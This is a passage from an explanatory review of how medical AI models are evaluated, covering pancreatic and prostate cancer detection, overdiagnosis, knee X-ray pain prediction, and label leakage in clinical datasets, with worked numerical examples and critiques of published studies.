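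ePAI probably flagged some of those 75 patients by chance. It marked the correct third of the pancreas in about 56 of them (75%). It also raised false alarms on 12% of healthy people at outside hospitals, and at that rate it would flag about 19 of 159 people even if none had cancer. In a separate comparison with 30 readers, half of them trainees, ePAI found 4 of 13 early cancers (31%) and the readers found 5.4% on average, but 13 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

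Li and colleagues calculate that in a high-risk group where about 4% have the cancer, between 50.9% and 90.0% of flags would be correct. But they base this range on ordinary diagnostic scans at the hospital that supplied the training data. With the specificity from the outside hospitals and the detection rate on the earlier scans, about 14% of flags would be correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, an October 2026 review, recommends that developers report a model's performance at the prevalence where they intend to use it.

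### Tissue models trained on metastasis and death

A cancer diagnosis is still a pathologist's judgment about a tissue sample. In prostate cancer, the pathologist also assigns a Gleason grade, which describes how far the glands have lost their normal structure and helps doctors decide whether to treat. Pathologists often disagree about the grade, but researchers can follow patients to see whose grades better predicted who would die of the disease.

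In *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021) tested a model trained on pathologists' grades against deaths among 2,807 men whose prostates had been removed 5 to 25 years earlier. For the 1,517 men whose original report included a grade, the model's C-index was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the reported grades. A model trained on expert labels therefore predicted death better than routine grading did, but the study did not show that it was better than the specialists who had labeled its training data.

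Developers can also train on the outcome itself. The usual method, which comes from the statistician David Cox, uses each death as a comparison. Suppose three patients are under observation with risk scores of 2, 1 and 0, and one dies. The method calculates

e^(score of the patient who died) / sum of e^(score) for everyone still under observation.

If the first patient died, this is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. If the third died, it is 0.09. Training adjusts the scores to make these values as large as possible across all deaths. Patients who leave the study count in every comparison up to the day they leave.

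In *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning on randomized phase III clinical trials* (2022), Esteva, Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict long-term outcomes from biopsy slides and clinical data. The data came from 5,654 men in five radiotherapy trials, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. The outcomes included death from prostate cancer and the spread of the cancer to distant parts of the body (metastasis). On men held out from training, the model predicted outcomes 9.2% to 14.6% better, in relative terms, than the risk groups in standard American guidelines. The FDA authorized a product based on this approach, ArteraAI Prostate, in 2025.

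That result does not clearly show that the model outperforms pathologists. The guidelines sort men into a few broad groups, so a continuous score has an advantage even if it uses the same information. The model also receives the pathologist's Gleason grade as an input. Because every man in the trials was treated, the model learned to predict who does badly after radiotherapy, not how the cancer would behave if left untreated.

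Training on outcomes can also reveal signs that pathologists do not grade. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), another Google team trained a model on survival and then examined which areas of tissue it associated with death. One pattern was small groups of tumor cells next to fat, which pathologists learned to recognize from examples. The model predicted five-year survival with modest accuracy (an AUROC of about 0.70).

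### The overdiagnosis objection

*Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019) argues that cancer has no true reference standard. A pathologist diagnoses cancer from how cells look at one moment, but whether a tumor is dangerous depends on what it does over years. Some tumors that pathologists call cancer would never cause symptoms. Diagnosing one of these is called overdiagnosis, and treating it can only harm the patient.

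A model can therefore predict its labels more accurately without helping anyone. Suppose that, of 1,000 women, seven have dangerous cancers and three have harmless tumors that a pathologist would also call cancer.

| | Dangerous cancers found | Harmless tumors found | Sensitivity according to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 60% |
| Model B | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 90% |

Model B looks much better, but its only effect is to send three more women for treatment they don't need.

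Studies of old records can hide this harm. If a radiologist cleared a woman with a harmless tumor that never caused symptoms, the study counts her as healthy and treats a model's flag as a false alarm. Once a hospital uses the model, the same flag leads to a biopsy, the pathologist finds cancer, and the flag counts as a correct detection.

Overdiagnosis is hard to measure because the estimate depends on the length of follow-up. Ryser and colleagues (2022) estimated that about 15% of the breast cancers found by screening American women every two years were overdiagnosed. In the trial that supplied Sybil's training scans, Patz and colleagues (2014) estimated that up to about 18% of the lung cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed, because the CT group had more cancers than a group screened with chest X-rays. After several more years of follow-up, the excess had almost disappeared, with 1,701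 cancers in the CT group and 1,681 in the X-ray group, so most of the tumors that had seemed harmless were probably cancers that CT had found early.

Adamson and Welch suggested training models on three categories: tissue that all pathologists call cancer, tissue that none do, and tissue on which they disagree. This would identify borderline cases, and doctors could then study what happens to them. But it would not identify tumors that all pathologists call cancer even though they would never cause harm.

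### Harder endpoints and their cost

The stronger reply is to use outcomes that matter to patients regardless of how a pathologist labels them. Interval cancers are the easiest of these to get data on. Most are found through symptoms, so few are overdiagnosed. Google's system flagged 25.0% of them in the 2026 British evaluation, which is better evidence of benefit than a higher count of all cancers. This result does not prove that finding them earlier would have changed the outcome, or show how many harmless tumors the system would also find. Advanced cancer and death are outcomes that matter more directly to patients than interval cancers do.

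The harder the endpoint, the rarer it is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, at the usual level of significance, researchers need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who have the outcome. The table applies this to a 20% change in three outcomes, using illustrative rates for a breast screening program.

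| Outcome | Change per 1,000 women | Women needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at screening | 6 to 7.2 | about 71,000 |
| Interval cancer | 2 to 1.6 | about 176,000 |
| Death from breast cancer | 0.5 to 0.4 | about 705,000 |

Studies in which the model and the radiologists read the same old scans need fewer people, but the outcomes still take time to appear. A pathologist's opinion can't distort a label based on deaths, but the label describes patients who received older treatments. The men in Esteva and colleagues' data, for example, entered their trials in the 1990s and 2000s, and treatment has changed since then.

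## Patient-reported pain as a label: the knee X-ray dispute

Labels based on deaths and later diagnoses can take years to collect, whereas patients can report their pain on the day of an X-ray, and no expert knows that pain better than they do. But people with similar joints can feel very different levels of pain because of stress, other illnesses or how they cope, so a model that predicts pain from an X-ray is not necessarily detecting disease.

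A leading success with pain labels and a leading warning about them both come from data collected by the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health. It enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, almost all of whom had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. In osteoarthritis, the cartilage and bone of a joint gradually break down. From 2004, staff at several clinical centers examined the participants every year, X-rayed their knees, and asked about their pain and habits.

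### What the standard grade misses

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe disease) on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, looking for signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. *Pain Points in Black and White* notes that the scale dates from a 1957 British study of a fairly small, nearly all-white group. The scale still affects who gets surgery because several American insurers require a grade of 3 or 4 before they approve a knee replacement, according to RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*.

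The grade is a poor guide to pain. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19% of the knees graded 0 in its test data were painful by a common cutoff, while 27% of those graded 4 were not.

The X-ray grade also explains little of why Black patients in the initiative reported more pain than other patients. Their average score was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale, and most of that gap remained among patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers had usually attributed the remainder to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested whether the grade instead misses damage that is more common in Black patients. The two explanations call for different treatment, because joint replacement can treat damage in the knee but not stress.

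### Training on pain instead of grades

Pierson and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where each observation was one knee at one visit. They developed the model on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. The label was a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain), based on the patient's answers to a survey about pain during activities such as straightening the knee.

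They started with a neural network that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. Its only input was an X-ray of both knees, which the team flipped where necessary so that the knee in question was always on the right. Training reduced

(reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on 19 X-ray features),

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The 19 features were the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 other radiologists' readings, which the team included to steer the network toward medically meaningful patterns. The model therefore still learned something from radiologists, but pain was its main target.

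The model's score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. To see how much of the racial gap each one accounted for, the team fitted the equation

pain = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if not) + c × severity,

in which b is the gap that remains between patients with equal severity. With no measure of severity, the gap was 10.6 points. It fell to 9.7 when the grade measured severity and to 6.1 when the model did.

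| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the model accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The team also simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with both severe pain and severe disease. Replacing the grade with the model's score, while keeping the number of "severe" knees the same, raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide. The rule also used a lenient definition of severe pain, which 38% of knees in the test data met.

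### Beer, refried beans and the clinical site

In a 2024 study, Dartmouth researchers Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling used data from the same initiative to show how little a successful prediction can mean. They trained the same type of network to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The study used more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUROCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

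Eating beans presumably doesn't leave a mark on the knee, so the network probably used shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the data but are unrelated to what the label is supposed to measure. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that identified the clinical center behind an X-ray with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centers.

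Those two facts are enough to produce a convincing score. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 patients at one center avoid beer, compared with 20% of 1,000 at another. A model that recognizes only the center, and ranks everyone at the first above everyone at the second, has an AUROC of 0.71:

- In 50% of pairs made up of one abstainer and one drinker, the abstainer comes from the first center and the drinker from the second, so the model ranks them correctly.
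- In about 42% of pairs, both come from the same center, so the model does no better than chance and gets half of them right.
- In the remaining 8%, the model ranks them the wrong way round.

Holding back some patients for testing does not expose this shortcut, because the test patients come from the same two centers.

Equipment can reveal which center took an X-ray, and *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a hip-fracture dataset in which the scanner's identity predicted the labels perfectly. A patient's sex or race can also serve as a shortcut if it is detectable in the image and correlates with a habit. NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) reports that the beer and bean models used race, gender, city and the type of X-ray machine. Attempts to remove such clues had only marginal success, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees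 show if you drink beer*, because the networks learned other clues instead. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Hill, Koback and Schilling caution that a network that can detect these variables does not necessarily use them for another task. Pain, unlike beer drinking, also plausibly has a source in the knee. Their result therefore doesn't refute the pain study, but it means that accurate predictions on new patients from the same centers are not enough to support it.

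The result also weakens an argument that Hill and Schilling had made. In their 2023 study, a model that read X-rays from the initiative explained 14% of the variation in pain. Hill and colleagues argued that such a figure sets a lower bound on how much of the pain comes from the knee's structure. But it is not a lower bound if the model can use shortcuts, because recognizing the center or the patient's sex could raise it. The team had cropped each image to the joint to exclude marks specific to a center, although cropping leaves differences in contrast or bone shape. The study's AUROC for detecting extreme pain was 0.78, not far above the 0.73 for predicting who avoids beer.

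### Which controls answer the warning

Pierson and colleagues anticipated much of this problem three years earlier. Their best control for the clinical site was to train the network on four of the initiative's five recruitment sites and test it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Everyone in each test came from the same site, so the model could not use the site to rank them. On average, the model still explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7%.

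This is strong evidence that the model does not depend on recognizing the site. The share of the racial gap it explained fell from 43% to 31%, which could mean that site contributed something to the main result, or only that each network had fewer patients to train on. The test does not rule out shortcuts that work at every site, such as age, sex, weight and race.

The team adjusted statistically for other factors that might explain the link between the model's score and reported pain. Before adjustment, a one-point difference in the score was associated with a 0.94-point difference in pain. Adjusting for race, income and education lowered this to 0.83. A separate adjustment for site, visit, age, sex, body mass index, smoking, drinking and several other traits lowered it from 0.94 to 0.77. The model also predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group.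 It must therefore use something besides these traits.

The controls for race are less conclusive about the 43% figure. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help improve racial disparities in healthcare?* mentions research in which AI models recognized patients' race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. Suppose Black and white patients have identical joint damage, but Black patients report 10 points more pain for reasons outside the knee. Suppose also that a model reads the damage correctly, recognizes race, and predicts 5 extra points of pain for every Black patient. This model would explain half the gap under the team's equation, although none of the gap comes from the knee. It would also pass the adjustment for race, because its reading of the damage would still predict pain among patients of the same race.

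Another of the team's experiments helps to separate these possibilities. They retrained the network without any Black patients, and it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. That network could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, so race recognition is unlikely to explain this result, although traits associated with race, such as weight, could have contributed. On average, networks trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Pierson and colleagues conclude that diverse data improved the model. It may have learned to detect damage that is more common in Black patients, but learning to recognize race could have produced the same improvement.

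The team also made heatmaps by covering small regions of an X-ray and recording how much the prediction changed. The regions with the largest effect were in and around the joint. Like the cropping test on retinal photographs, this suggests that the model didn't rely on marks at the edge of the image, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. *Mask of Truth*, a study of how networks respond when parts of medical images are hidden, warns that a model can focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature. Bone around the joint could reveal a patient's age or sex as well as disease.

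Results from MRI are harder to interpret. About a fifth of the observations had MRI scans, which show cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays do not. In this subset, radiologists' MRI readings accounted for 2% of the racial gap, while the model's X-ray score accounted for 52%. If joint damage caused much of the gap, one might expect the MRI readings to capture more of it. Either the MRI scoring system misses the relevant damage too, or part of the model's signal is not damage. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* found that readings of X-ray features were a slightly better guide to pain than MRI readings, which makes the comparison less worrying.

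Later X-rays offer some evidence that the model detects disease. Among patients with the same current grade, those with worse model scores tended to have worse grades at follow-up. The effect was small (0.07 standard deviations per standard deviation of the model's score), and age or weight might explain some of it. But a radiologist assigned the later grade, so differences in how patients report pain could not have produced the result directly.

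Comparing two knees of the same person would be more convincing. Chang, Felson and colleagues (2020) used this design with MRI scans from the initiative in *Assessment of knee pain from MR imaging using a convolutional Siamese network*. They studied people with frequent pain in only one knee and trained a network on pairs of scans, one of each knee. Race, age, clinical center and general stress are the same for both knees, so the network can't use them to identify the painful one. Pierson and colleagues had a pain score for each knee, so researchers could apply the same test to their X-ray model.

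### Causes of pain outside the knee

Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, drew a much stronger conclusion than the evidence allows. He said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else," and argued that AI could not have captured the pain otherwise. The beer experiment is a counterexample to that argument. Even if the model's signal is entirely disease, it leaves 57% of the racial gap and 84% of the variation in pain unexplained.

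Some of the unexplained variation is error in the pain scores. Hill and colleagues note that one person's score must change by at least 20 points to clearly exceed measurement error. Random error matters less here than systematic differences between groups in what patients feel or report. A model can learn those differences if the image shows which group a patient belongs to.

Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in osteoarthritis pain at the University of North Carolina, says in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that X-rays will never match the experience of pain perfectly, however anyone scores them, and that patients' own reports are the best measure. The article also describes psychological and social causes of pain, including the higher rates of stress that Black patients experience because of systemic racism. Staja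 Booker, a nurse scientist at the University of Florida, adds that many Black patients have to convince clinicians that their pain is real.

These views are compatible with a model that finds some overlooked damage, but they also show why a high pain prediction alone should not determine who has surgery. If the prediction reflects damage that the grade missed, the patient may benefit from a knee replacement. If it reflects race or another trait correlated with pain, the patient could have a major operation that leaves the cause untreated. Amanda Nelson, a colleague of Allen's, suspects that the model may detect bone hardening just below the cartilage, but Pierson and colleagues could not identify the features it uses.

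### Testing the result on other patients

When a model is trained on four sites and tested on the fifth, all the volunteers still come from one study, which recruited and X-rayed them under a common protocol. Pierson and colleagues said their findings needed validation in independent populations. The Dartmouth pain model has similar overall accuracy, but it used data from the same initiative and so cannot provide that validation.

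Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, tried to predict pain from the X-rays of ordinary hospital patients. They used 33,138 knee X-rays from 17,157 patients at Emory University's hospitals, with pain scores from 0 to 10 that staff had recorded within a week of the X-ray. Four approaches were off by an average of 2.0 to 2.2 points, with similar error patterns across racial groups. The conference abstract does not compare this with guessing the average score for everyone, so it is unclear how much the X-rays contributed. The team also did not test whether the predictions accounted for the racial gap in pain, which was Pierson and colleagues' main finding.

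The Emory data would allow such a test. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes X-rays from 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black. Black patients rated their knee pain 4.7 out of 10 on average, and white patients rated theirs 3.6. Researchers could run the original model on these X-rays without retraining it and see how much of that gap it accounts for. They would first need radiologists to grade a sample of the knees, because the dataset's Kellgren–Lawrence grades come from another AI model, and Price and colleagues did not systematically check its accuracy on these patients.

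## Audits of published models: label leakage

The network that predicted beer drinking probably used clues unrelated to the knee. Medical data also contain clues that are too closely tied to the label, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis. A model has label leakage when it relies on such clues, which would be missing or useless in practice.

Leakage can arise when staff record information after the event, when the inputs define the label, when the data contain traces of treatment, or when developers collect data from sick and healthy patients in different ways.

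### Diagnosis codes recorded after discharge

After a patient leaves an American hospital, staff translate the record into standard diagnosis codes, largely for billing. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well these codes alone predict whether a patient dies in the hospital.

The researchers used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients who came to the emergency department or intensive care unit of a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The data covered 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. Leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, the researchers trained three common types of model on the codes from earlier admissions and tested them on later admissions of different patients. The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that had used much more of the record.

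The strongest predictors in these models were codes that staff usually enter after the patient has died or when doctors already expect the death. In one model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, which would raise a 2% risk to 82%. Brain death multiplied the odds by 113 and palliative care by 98. The other two models relied heavily on codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders.

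Even a code for a minor injury can reveal the outcome. The code for a scratched cornea was the 17th most important input in one model, perhaps because staff record minor injuries when a patient has no more serious problem.

Ramadan and colleagues describe a patient who arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, the record lists only "abdominal pain." The final codes include everything that followed, so a model trained on them learns to predict death from events late in the illness, such as septic shock and cardiac arrest.

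The team then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome during the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. Those codes are assigned after discharge, according to the documentation for both databases.

The review shows how often researchers make this mistake, but not how much it raised each study's score. In the experiment, the team did not measure how well they could predict death using only the codes for conditions doctors know about on arrival, such as diabetes or a broken leg. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in private hospital data, which outsiders cannot check, but they have no direct evidence.

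### Questionnaires that define their own label

Several studies have reported accuracies above 95% for models that screen for autism using two public datasets. In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) found that these models had little to learn. In the first dataset, parents answered ten questions about a toddler, and the label was "yes" if the total score was above 3. This rule reproduced the label in all 1,054 records, so a model that receives the answers only has to learn to add them up.

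The second dataset covers 6,075 older children and adults, who answered a similar questionnaire. Nobody who scored below 6 had a positive label, but 1,076 of the 2,880 people who scored 6 or more had a negative one, so the rule is only approximate. Ben Ammar and Karamti combined the datasets and removed the leaking inputs in stages.

| Inputs | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total score, answers and background details | 1.000 |
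| Answers and background details | 0.946 |
| Background details only | 0.766 |
| Background details only, toddlers | 0.615 |
| Background details only, older group | 0.733 |

The background details (age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism) predicted the label better in the combined data than in either dataset alone, which suggests another leak. About 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with 30% of the older group, so a model could gain accuracy just by distinguishing the two datasets. Without any information about age, the AUROC fell to 0.536, barely above chance.

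More sophisticated models did not help. The best models of three different types had AUROCs within 0.04 of one another when they used only the background details. None of these scores measures how well a model detects autism, because neither dataset includes a clinician's diagnosis.

Developers sometimes recognize this kind of leakage and defend the model anyway. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* describes a Tanzanian model that used blood pressure both as an input and to define the label. The developers concede that the model does not predict future disease, but argue that it can recognize a pattern of high readings more reliably than a clinician who checks one reading at a busy visit. That is a reasonable use, but the AUROC is weak evidence for it. They also tested the model on an independent dataset, but that does not remove the leak if the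 same blood pressure thresholds define the label there.

### Traces of treatment

A prescription can reveal a diagnosis that nobody has recorded yet. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used health records from across Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure. They trained a model on the 2013 records of 823,627 people and tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people, excluding anyone who already had the diagnosis. The test AUROC was 0.870, and the model went into use in the state.

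Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, pointed out that five of the six most important inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure were drugs for that condition. The model may therefore have been finding patients whose doctors were already treating the condition but had not recorded the diagnosis. The doctor who prescribed the drugs would learn nothing new from an alert about such a patient.

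The criticism is serious but does not show that the whole result is false. Some of these drugs also treat heart failure or kidney disease, so not everyone taking them had high blood pressure. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the AUROC without the leak, which would have shown how much the drugs contributed to it. The journal invited a reply, but the model's corresponding author did not respond.

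Their letter gives a separate example of how large the effect can be. Using data on COVID-19 patients, they predicted admission to intensive care with and without information about mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after admission to intensive care. Removing the ventilation information lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the positive predictive value from 49% to 17%.

Images can show treatment too. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He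 then checked every test image labeled as a collapsed lung and found drains in 80% of them.

The network's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for cases without one. It therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a patient with a drain is usually out of danger.

The radiologist might easily have overlooked the pattern, so the team also tried to find it automatically. They grouped the collapsed-lung images by how similarly the network represented them and compared the groups' error rates. A drain was visible in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The same method failed to separate the important subgroups in a set of bone X-rays, so it can assist a human reviewer but not replace one.

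Newer models still have this problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large models pretrained on many medical images. Simple classifiers trained on these models' outputs mostly did well on small collapsed lungs with a chest tube but no better than chance on those without one. Chest tubes can also make a model look biased. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a gap in accuracy between men and women was no longer detectable once both groups had the same share of chest tubes.

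### Patient numbers that revealed cancer

In 2008, Siemens supplied mammography data for the KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. Contestants received measurements of suspicious spots in images from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. The winning team, Perlich, Melville and colleagues, noticed that the patients' identification numbers predicted the disease (*Breast Cancer Identification*, 2008).

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
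|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone with cancer. The team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients when they didn't use the patient numbers, but got to about 1,100 when they did. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to increase the number of cancers.

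Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem, because the images also differed between sources. The team trained a model to guess a patient's number range from image measurements of non-cancerous spots alone. It identified the first range with an AUROC of 0.865 and the last with 0.75. Any contestant's model could have used these differences without anyone knowing.

The same researchers found a different leak in a contest to predict pneumonia caught in the hospital (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009, *Medical Data Mining*). The organizers had deleted the pneumonia codes contestants were supposed to predict. This left some patients with no conditions listed in their records, and these patients had pneumonia. Predicting from the traces of deletion alone gave an AUROC of about 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the winning entry.

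A small change to one model could have revealed the leak. The model's AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when it treated each number of diagnosis codes as a separate category instead of treating the number as a quantity, which allowed "no codes" to have its own effect. Rosset and colleagues recommend investigating any improvement that seems too large for the change that produced it.

Similar problems can arise when developers cut records to different lengths. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers often end a sepsis patient's record when the sepsis begins but keep the whole hospital stay for everyone else. A model can then learn that a long stay, or coming off a ventilator shortly before going home, means the patient has no sepsis.

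### Predicting from what clinicians do

Some inputs are available at prediction time but may still give a doctor no new information. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates data that clinicians initiate from data about the patient's physiology. A decision to order an unusual test belongs to the first group because it reflects a clinician's suspicion, while the test result belongs to the second. A routine order that every patient receives also belongs to the second group because it involves no judgment about the individual.

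The decision to test can be more informative than the result, since a blood test in the middle of the night often means that someone was worried about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite research on white blood cell counts in which patients with abnormal results were more likely to survive three years than patients with normal results from tests done at unusual times.

To find out how much such decisions predict, the team used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records listed charges for items such as tests, drugs and procedures, but not test results, vital signs or notes. The team trained a neural network on charges from the first calendar day and basic information such as age, insurance and type of admission. They compared it with published models that had used the full records of 216,221 patients.

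| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders." Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will die, and physicians order an urgent test for 100 patients, including 16 of those 20. A model that flags every patient with an order catches 80% of the deaths, wrongly flags 84 of the other 980 patients and has an AUROC of about 0.86. But it flags only patients the physicians already suspected were at risk, and it misses the same four deaths they did.

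Such a model could also mislead physicians. A physician who suspects a heart attack may order a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A normal result lowers the physician's suspicion, but a model that relies on the test order may still report a high risk, and the physician may order more tests to find out why.

The comparison is limited because the two sets of models used different patients and hospitals. The charge data were also at a disadvantage, since a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of information. Age, insurance and type of admission already accounted for most of the predictive power, so the 0.89 did not come entirely from clinicians' decisions. The gap for deaths is also larger than it looks, because an AUROC of 0.89 means ranking 11% of pairs wrongly, more than twice the 5% for full records. The study shows that a model could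 score well without physiological measurements, but not that the published models worked that way.

Lasko and colleagues argue that a model isn't cheating when it uses such information, since radiologists also want to know who ordered an X-ray and why. This is a good argument if a hospital wants the best available estimate, for example to plan staffing (a use that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest), but a poor one if it wants to catch what its doctors have missed. A model that relies on these clues may also make more errors at another hospital, where doctors order tests for different reasons.

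### The parallel with a weak label in the prompt

A model can use a test order as a sign of the clinician's opinion instead of learning to judge the case itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* created a similar shortcut by adding a sentence that gave the student model its supervisor's answer.

The parallel is closest when the label is also a doctor's opinion. In the Maine study, the label was a recorded diagnosis, and doctors had often prescribed the blood pressure drugs after making that diagnosis. If a doctor was wrong, the prescription and the label would both be wrong, and training would reward the model for repeating the error.

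The parallel with the OpenAI student is weaker when the label is an outcome such as death. That student could match every training label by copying its supervisor's answer. A model that copied physicians' suspicions would be wrong whenever they were, so training on deaths rewards it for correcting them. It might learn, for instance, that physicians usually order a particular test as a precaution. Whether it can do better than the physicians depends on what else is in the record.

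The two problems also have opposite effects on the score. In the OpenAI experiment, scoring the student against true labels exposed the failure, because its improvement over the supervisor almost vanished. Leakage raises a model's score even against true labels. Patients with a brain death code really did die, so a better reference standard would not reveal that the model is useless. To find leakage, developers have to examine where each input came from and when it became available.

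### Timestamps, prediction times and baselines

The basic protection against label leakage is to set the time of prediction before building the model, then use only information available by then to predict a later outcome. Many studies don't do this. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Only 46 clearly predicted a future outcome, while 122 identified disease already present.

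Ramadan and colleagues recommend treating each item as available only from the time the computer system stored it. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory stores the result at 9:30. A model predicting at 9:00 must not use that result, even if the record dates the test to 8:00.

Other time markers can mislead. American hospitals mark whether each coded condition was present on admission, but staff add this mark after they assign the codes. A patient may have had a marked condition on arrival without anyone knowing about it, so its code may still be unsafe to use. MIMIC has no storage times for its codes, so researchers may have to use codes from earlier admissions instead. Ramadan and colleagues also want papers to state where each type of input came from and when it would be available.

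Storage times would catch the hospital codes but not most of the other leaks.

| Leak | Would storage times catch it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Codes assigned after discharge | Yes | Use codes from earlier admissions |
| Answers that define an autism label | No | Take labels from clinical diagnoses |
| Drugs prescribed before a recorded diagnosis | No | Exclude patients already on treatment |
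| Chest drains | No | Report results for X-rays without drains |
| Differences between sources of images | No | Collect sick and healthy patients in the same way |

Fever and a racing heart can appear in the record before anyone formally diagnoses sepsis, but by then the condition may already be obvious to the staff. A sepsis alert, such as the one sold by the health-records company Epic, could therefore use only information recorded before the diagnosis and still come too late to help.

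Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that developers train a baseline model only on what clinicians did and another model on the full record, then report the difference in performance. In the example with 1,000 patients, an AUROC of 0.87 from the full record would be unimpressive because the test orders alone gave 0.86. The comparison should use the same patients and prediction time for both models, which the published benchmarks did not do.

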